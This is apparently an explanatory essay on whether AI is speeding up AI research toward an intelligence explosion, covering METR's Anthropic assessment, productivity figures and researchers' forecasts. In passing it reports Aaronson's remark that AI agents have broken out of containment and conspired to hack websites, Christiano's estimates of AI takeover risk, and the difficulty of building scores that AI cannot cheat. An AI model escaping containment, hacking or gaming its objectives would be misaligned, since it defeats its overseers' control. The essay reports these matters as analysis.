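Anthropic has found some improvement in a narrower kind of judgement. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how each session turned out, rated the suggestion of Anthropic's best model above the human choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these figures don't mean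 that the model has better judgement than the staff. The rise between the two dates is more informative, though it still depends on Claude as the judge.

Ordinary professional work mixes easily checked steps with judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own staff's work, using the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

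On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A system with that bias would choose the wrong changes to build on during recursive self-improvement.

### Longer tasks

The tasks that AI can finish have become much longer. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, has risen from seconds to more than a working day in under four years. Understanding AI gives the first five of these figures, and Anthropic the last:

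| Model | Date | Time a person would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The last figure is only a minimum because METR was running out of long enough tasks. In January 2026 it had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The tasks are mostly software engineering, where success is easy to define and an agent can test its own work.

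If a model fails half the time, somebody has to check everything it does. METR therefore also publishes the length of task at which a model should succeed 80% of the time. Metavert notes that this length is always much shorter than the 50% length, and more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

### What the developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how their researchers use AI. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not the quality.

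Staff estimates are lower. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 worth.

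Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The agents may explain only part of the increase, since OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal. A clearer sign of the agents' usefulness is that attendance fell during 2026 at the sessions several teams held to help researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

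In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

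Both companies benefit if investors and customers believe that their models are powerful, and some outside researchers distrust the whole subject. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were jumping on a self-improvement "hype train", as quoted in Scientific American. The companies' caveats make it less plausible that they are simply exaggerating, but lines of code and hours of agent time measure activity rather than how much sooner a better model arrives.

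### Testing the speed-up from outside

A controlled experiment would be the cleanest test, and METR has run two with software developers. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. In the first experiment, AI models from early 2025 slowed developers down. Newer data, which METR (2026) summarised in February, point towards a speed-up.

The size of that speed-up is uncertain because the method is becoming less reliable. Developers now expect AI to help so much that METR is missing many of the tasks where AI would help most, and probably the most active AI users as well. METR (2026) therefore regards its estimate as a likely lower bound. The second trial also paid developers $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first, which may have changed who took part.

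Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. When METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had affected their work, the median answers were a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value. The two may differ partly because AI makes it easy to do things that were barely worth doing before.

No controlled experiment has compared an entire AI company with and without AI. The nearest substitute is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data on staffing, computing power and model performance, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It compared Anthropic's recent progress with that between March 2024 and October 2025.

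Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

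The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models might have been too low, which would make later progress look faster, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The case for a lasting acceleration relies partly on unreleased models.

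Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and say where the gaps were. Its assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's own announcement, but weaker than a study whose data other researchers can analyse.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the indicators in that version implied a speedup of 1.97.

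### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have more than doubled the speed of researchers if it has doubled the speed of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

If training compute and better software had contributed equally to progress, and only software sped up, it would have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the total speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

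Better software requires both labour and chips for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is greater still, perhaps ten times what the researchers would provide without AI. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from the company's internal models.

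The agreement between ten and twelve may be a coincidence, because other estimates of the same relationship differ widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had said that doubling would require roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing, which Redwood takes to mean about 40 times. Because the proposed multipliers range from five to 40, staff estimates of their own productivity can't be used to work out how much faster a company is progressing.

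According to Globaia, METR concluded that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Do the gains compound?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives the longest public record of overall progress. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, steady growth in spending and human research would produce a steady rise like this without a feedback loop.

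The index sped up in 2024, before AI was doing much research. Epoch AI links that acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

In November 2026 the best score jumped again when Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this beat the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days, though Epoch's staff found it much weaker on their own work. A single jump could come from a larger training run, better data or a new technique, with or without AI's help, so the index alone is not enough to tell whether the cause is a feedback loop in AI research or more spending.

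METR's assessment is better evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. That rules out the simplest version of the spending explanation. But Anthropic could still have spent more on other things, such as chips for experiments. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also among the parts that Anthropic removed.

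Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a doubling alone doesn't show that progress is compounding. Evidence of compounding would be a speed-up that kept growing with each new model used in the research, for example from two times to three and then five, without a matching rise in other inputs. Cotra's argument suggests that AI's contribution may already be growing even while the speed-up stays at two times, because as ideas get harder to find, AI has to contribute more just to maintain that speed. How much more depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β in Jones's model), which nobody has measured well for AI research.

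Another approach is to see whether newer models are better at improving AI, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from being better at ordinary tasks. Anthropic's training-code test offers some evidence that they are, since the rise from 3 to 52 times shows successive models getting better at one step of AI development. The test doesn't show how much this improvement speeds up development of the next model.

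Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. An AI therefore did a substantial part of the work of preparing a stronger AI. But the experiment covered only a small part of what an intelligence explosion would involve, because the work improved the stronger model's behaviour and was not meant to make it more capable, and nobody then used that model to train a third.

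Several companies now exist to pursue full recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names Recursive, which describes its goal as "safe, self-improving superintelligence", along with Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Conitzer, a computer scientist, finds less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement than for AI's abilities in areas such as hacking. As an informal test, he asked a public AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single instruction, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many and apparently had some success. The model it built, using the little computing power available to an ordinary user, was far less capable than the AI that built it.

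## Why do researchers disagree about whether it will happen?

AI already speeds up AI research, but this could lead either to an explosion or to a feedback loop that soon fades. Forecasts depend on what people expect to hold research back once AI does most of the work, and on whether they think a huge supply of AI labour could overcome it.

### The argument from research effort

The main argument for very fast progress starts from how quickly AI's research effort is growing. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse measure this effort by the number of human researchers needed to make the same contribution. They estimate that AI's effort could grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent.

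Suppose AI's research effort has just caught up with that of all human researchers combined, and each effort counts as 100. A year later, humans contribute 104 and AI contributes 2,500. The total has risen 13-fold, from 200 to 2,604.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI effort is growing at least 600 times as fast as human effort, because AI effort grows 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent, while human effort grows by 4 per cent. If the AI growth rate fell to a hundredth of its present level, AI effort would still grow by 24 per cent a year, six times as fast as human effort.

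This makes the argument look stronger than it is. At 24 per cent a year, effort grows less than ninefold in a decade, but in MacAskill and Moorhouse's own model, fitting a century of technological progress into ten years requires a 600-fold increase. The comparison also depends on how one measures growth. On their figures, AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, so AI effort doubles about 80 times as fast. If each AI doubling took a hundred times as long, AI effort would grow slightly more slowly than human effort.

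MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario is a better test. In it, AI catches up with human researchers only after power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and no software feedback loop follows. AI systems still become 2.5 times more efficient each year and the chips available to run them double, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (They write "ten billion-fold" at one point, but 5^10 is about ten million.) They raise the required increase to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and growth in the conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of about a thousand.

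So their conclusion about technology as a whole does not depend on an intelligence explosion. It requires enough chips and AI that can do almost all of the thinking in research, which they consider likely within two decades. They give roughly even odds that the software loop would also accelerate, which would make progress even faster.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of the argument about AI research in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that hundreds of millions of AI systems working as researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

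Both versions treat more copies of an AI as more researchers, and the main objections are about how much research those copies could do.

### Experiments need chips

AI systems that do research have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips that could otherwise run more of those systems or serve the company's paying customers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 11 of them brought up computing power as a limit.

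MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a shortage of experiments would make careful thought more valuable. A company could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments, designing them and analysing the results. In AI research, this would help most if thought and small tests could predict what works in a full-sized model, but so far the results of small tests don't transfer reliably.

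The underlying dispute is about how far labour can replace computing power. In Cotra's square-root model, 10,000 times the labour would make software progress 100 times as fast. But if each advance takes a fixed number of experiments, however cleverly researchers choose them, extra labour adds nothing once all the chips are busy. Researchers can't easily tell from past data which case is right, because companies have been adding researchers and chips at the same time.

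Five of the interviewees thought data could also be a limit. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes how he and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, studied progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. They compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial text.

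Patel argues that machine-learning researchers did this work without being experts in anything else, so AI that can do machine-learning research could do it too. The study does not cover the later stages of training, which may need other kinds of data.

### Ideas get harder to find

MacAskill and Moorhouse include both this objection and duplicated work in their model, so a decade of progress at ten times the usual speed takes 600 times as much effort, rather than ten times as much.

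They answer that AI labour could grow faster than research gets harder. For AI research with a fixed stock of chips, whether this happens depends on the returns to research, and existing estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think there is much left to discover. By one rough measure, based on the computation a human brain has performed by adulthood, language models learn about 100,000 times less efficiently than people. The brain is evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that researchers would find the methods quickly.

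Genewein and colleagues point out that in finite systems, self-reinforcing growth normally bends into an S-shape long before it reaches a singularity, and that nobody knows at what point this would happen for automated AI research. Both sides can accept that progress will level off eventually. If it levels off after a threefold gain in efficiency, there will be no real explosion. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario, by contrast, the software loop adds another factor of a million within ten years.

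### The last tenth of the work

Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI makes 90 days of the work instant, but the other 10 days still need people working at human speed. The project now takes 10 days, a tenfold speed-up, and improving the AI's share further cannot shorten it. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI did its share ten times faster instead of instantly, the project would take 19 days, a speed-up of only about fivefold.

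The example offers only limited reassurance, because a tenfold speed-up would already be enormous. The limit also rises steeply as the share of work left to humans shrinks. A project can go at most 2 times as fast if half of the work becomes instant, 10 times as fast if 90 per cent does, and 100 times as fast if 99 per cent does. Progress might therefore speed up only modestly for a long time and then abruptly, when AI takes over the last few human tasks.

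Companies would have a strong incentive to automate those tasks. A professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could run whole research cycles, humans would be the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means".

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not hold back the rest. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could together produce a century's worth. This is a good answer for technology as a whole, but a weaker one for a single project whose steps are all necessary. A company can't finish a new model without training it, however quickly it does everything else.

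### Judgement may lag behind skill

Much of the work left for people may be deciding what to try. Fifteen of the interviewees distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would generate ideas easily but struggle to tell good ones from bad. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. The poor results on tests of research taste fit this worry.

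Patel thinks AI research needs less of this judgement than people assume. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) uses mathematics as its main example. AI recently took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions, and responds that AI solved the problem without that ability.

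Patel also argues that this kind of skill is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can matter more to them than answers to many individual questions. AI companies mainly want cheaper training and smarter models, and a method that achieves this is valuable even if nobody can explain why it works.

Patel gives the transformer as an example. Before a 2017 paper introduced it, many researchers had recognised that attention, its central mechanism, was useful. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Perhaps a tireless AI that combined ideas from neighbouring fields would have done so.

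But the example relies on hindsight. At the time, attention was one of many promising ideas, and researchers would have had to test the others too. If AI makes up for poor judgement by trying more ideas, it needs more experiments and therefore more chips. The objections that judgement and computing power will be scarce are therefore stronger together than either is alone.

Cindy Wu raised another difficulty in a comment. An AI can only improve a score after somebody has defined it, and most of the work is turning a vague goal into a score that the AI can't cheat. In the later discussion, Patel replied that pre-training already has a natural score, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Another could be how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. Improvements also tend to help with tasks beyond the original test. For example, researchers invented the transformer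 for translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images.

This is a reasonable answer for pre-training, but it is less convincing for the finished product. Two models can have almost the same overall benchmark score and differ greatly on professional work, as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did when Epoch AI's staff graded them.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new technology changes society only as fast as people and institutions can adapt to it, which often takes decades. Genewein and colleagues treat this view as the main alternative to expecting radical change. On this view, AI's effects could be profound, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for societies to adjust.

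Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims: that AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Slow adoption mainly counts against the third. A hospital might take years to approve an AI system, but a frontier developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies before most of the economy had changed much.

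Slow adoption could still weaken the loop by reducing the money available for chips. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to persuade investors.

Falling prices should make adoption easier. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Regulation and lack of trust could slow adoption even at that price.

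### Has anyone seen it happen?

Some sceptics appeal to the historical record. El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that sixty years after Good's paper there had been "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion. No system had kept improving itself in an open-ended way without people. In experiments, gains had been modest and had levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers had made every major breakthrough in model design.

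The central claim still holds a year later. AI does much more of the research, but people still set the priorities, and nobody has shown a sustained loop running without them. But for most of those sixty years, no machine could do any AI research, so even a firm believer in Good's argument would not have expected an explosion. The record became a serious test of his argument only recently, when AI began to do a substantial share of the work.

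Several of the supporting claims are now out of date. AI agents have since devised training methods that beat the ideas of experienced researchers on chosen benchmarks. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "led" more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. That figure depends partly on how "led" is defined, and METR found limits on what AI can contribute alone, so El Louadi's narrower point that no model had come up with a fundamentally new design may still be right.

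El Louadi also saw no acceleration in the data. But the line for actual progress in the paper's main chart shows the improvement that a standard formula predicts from the growth in training compute, not the measured performance of models. That line could not have shown software progress speeding up, even if it had sped up. Measured scores, including those in METR's assessment of Anthropic, do show an acceleration.

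A second chart shows annual spending on research and development rising from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The rise in spending is better evidence, because it fits the view that companies have made progress by using more resources.

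The computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws almost the opposite lesson from recent history. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues agreed on the warning signs of an AI takeover. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and AI would solve major mathematical problems. Aaronson says all this has now happened, and he has no patience with people who demand a new sign each time AI produces the previous one.

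That criticism is fair when applied to people who said AI would never do these things. But none of the signs is evidence that improvements in AI research compound, so sceptics who asked for that evidence from the beginning still haven't been given it.

### What 25 researchers thought

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They had invited 182, found through research papers, conference workshops and personal contacts. Of the 25 who accepted, seven worked at frontier developers and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks.

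Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 doubted that technical limits would allow explosive growth. Many evidently thought an explosion was uncertain but serious enough to worry about.

The interviewees differed most clearly by workplace. Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

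Company researchers and academics may disagree partly because they have seen different things. One former employee of a frontier developer said that people inside the companies had watched a series of arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Academics remember decades of broken promises about AI. The groups also face different pressures. Company researchers described regular discussions of self-improvement, which their leaders encouraged, while a PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being called "a bit of a crackpot". People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, and the companies benefit when investors believe in it too. Company researchers are better informed, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been chosen at random.

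Twenty interviewees gave a clear opinion on whether companies would release AI that could significantly speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep it for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought release would depend on the company or on government action.

The study is better evidence of why people hold their opinions than of how common those opinions are. Only one in seven of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts. A single researcher identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

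The answers also predate most of the evidence from 2026. When Field and colleagues asked what would change people's minds, one professor suggested AI that could write 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a popular software library for building AI models. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has since helped translate Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. Others had mentioned discovering new algorithms, which AI has also done. If interviewed again, researchers might be more confident that AI can automate AI research, though not necessarily that an explosion would follow.

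### Forecasts in November 2026

Several well-known forecasters have recently moved towards earlier dates. At the start of 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In the November essay, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, perhaps as early as 2027. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

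Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board, expects even faster progress. He told Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same period closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. These are his personal views, not the board's.

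*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week earlier, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano had warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. His reasons for changing his mind included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month, and METR's finding about the pace of progress at Anthropic.

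These forecasts are not independent. Patel and Christiano both rely heavily on the mathematical results and on METR's assessment. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already begun to think that enormous changes might come within months, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview pushed him further in that direction. If success in mathematics turns out to be a poor guide to AI research, all three would have to revise their forecasts.

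Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the estimates of returns to software research, is more sceptical. In a November discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

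Erdil has also moved towards earlier dates. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why human-level AI might take another three decades. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil said some of his past predictions had been too conservative. For example, he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

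### The beliefs behind the numbers

Erdil told Patel that he disagrees with Kokotajlo and Christiano mainly about a software-only explosion. By this he means a loop that improves efficiency by many factors of ten before it fades, perhaps bringing ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence justifies only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of this over the next three years.

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and more likely than not that progress will then accelerate a great deal. He expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly as a result.

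Disagreement about one step can produce most of the gap. Suppose two people both see an 80 per cent chance that AI will automate AI research by 2029. If one sees a 25 per cent chance that this automation would lead to an explosion in time, and the other sees a 70 per cent chance, their overall forecasts are 20 and 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show how people can agree about what AI will soon be able to do and still reach forecasts as far apart as Erdil's and Kokotajlo's.

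Better evidence about present abilities would therefore settle only part of the dispute. It would help test Patel's claim that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is already good at, because developers can measure how often AI's ideas work in full-sized models. It is harder to know how progress responds when research labour grows much faster than the supply of chips, since no company has yet been in that position for long.

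Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even the lower probability is high enough for the world to need a serious plan. People will soon be able to check their predictions for 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam (a large online games store) and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

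## Is a single exploding mind the right picture?

The usual picture of an intelligence explosion is one mind, or one company's AI, that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else. Some researchers at Google disagree, arguing that the great leaps in intelligence have come from new ways of organising many minds. They may well be right that advanced AI will consist of many interacting agents. But their evidence that the next leap will come from social organisation is weak, and many agents can still have a single owner.

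### What the word makes people look for

An explosion is fast, starts at a definite moment and spreads from one place. People who use the word for AI tend to look for the same features, and the heads of the leading companies often discuss whether that moment has come. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". Elon Musk agrees, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says the world is in its "foothills". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", which avoids the question of when it started, since an exponential curve has no special starting point.

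The word "explosion" also obscures the different interests people have in AI. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor, the neutrons are all alike and nobody owns them. AI systems have owners, customers and regulators, and the same system can make one person rich and put another out of work. Axios quotes a post in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Google's chief technology officer for technology and society, worries that democracies, economies and legal systems cannot absorb AI at its present pace. His quoted remarks don't mention thresholds.

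### An explosion that grows like a city

Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the best-known alternative to the single-mind picture. In the *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence was never an individual property. They say each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new kind of group that could think better than its members.

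They begin with primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of their social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Language then let each generation build on the knowledge of the last. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved knowledge into institutions that outlasted the people in them. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, so in that respect the system was more intelligent than he was. Language models continue the series because they learn from the written record of people communicating with one another.

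Evans and colleagues expect the next step to come from agents that copy themselves. An agent with a hard problem could create several copies, give each a different part and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could set up a smaller group, which would disband once it found the answer. People would belong to these groups too. One person might direct many agents, one AI might serve many people, or many of both might work together. With billions of people and eventually trillions of agents, intelligence would grow "like a city".

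A city needs institutions such as courts, which work because judge, lawyer and juror are defined roles, whoever fills them. Evans and colleagues want similar roles for agents because they think the main way of making AI behave well, training it on human feedback, resembles a parent correcting a child and will not scale to billions of agents. They also want government AI systems to check those of companies, and vice versa. They warn that policies designed for a "monolithic singularity" may be aimed at preventing a technology that will never exist.

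The history supports their case less than it seems to. The research on primates links larger groups to larger brains, so in that example the individuals improved as well. In the later examples, human brains changed so slowly that there was little alternative to better organisation. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could improve itself: better designs, a growing stock of reusable knowledge, and better division of labour. Recent human progress came mostly from knowledge and division of labour. But developers can change an AI's design quickly and precisely, which nobody could do with genes, so better designs may matter far more for AI than they did for people.

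### The debate inside a model

The essay's most original evidence comes from the steps that reasoning models write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, claim that these steps resemble a conversation between people with different views, and that this helps the models reason well.

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational moves in the models' written reasoning: asking a question and answering it, switching to a different viewpoint, setting viewpoints against each other, and reconciling them. The comparison controlled for the difficulty of each problem and the length of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage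 points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, 21 points more likely to switch viewpoint, and 19 points more likely to reconcile viewpoints. The increases for QwQ-32B were larger and included 29 points for setting viewpoints against each other. Kim and colleagues report no such increase in conflict for DeepSeek-R1, although a broader category that includes disagreement and tension rose by 16 points.

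Gemini also divided the working into separate voices. In one chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. To check its reliability, Kim and colleagues gave Gemini 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test can't show how often Gemini would find several voices in the notes of one person who keeps having second thoughts.

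Counting conversational moves doesn't show whether they help, so Kim and colleagues also altered a model's internal activity directly. In a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model then attempted 1,024 number puzzles, typically of the kind "make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4", which can be answered with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

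This is a large effect, but it may have little to do with conversation in general. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy only about four points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results and go back to try a different approach more often. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, habits like these account for roughly a fifth of the gain. Some of the rest could come from a clash of viewpoints, but a well-timed "Oh!" might also just stop a single line of thought from going further wrong.

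In a last set of experiments, they trained small models on the same puzzles, with rewards only for correct answers and the right format. One model began to ask itself questions and raise objections more often, though nothing rewarded it for doing so. It barely learned to reconcile the competing ideas. Other models first studied worked solutions, written either as dialogues or as monologues, and then went through the same training:

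| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

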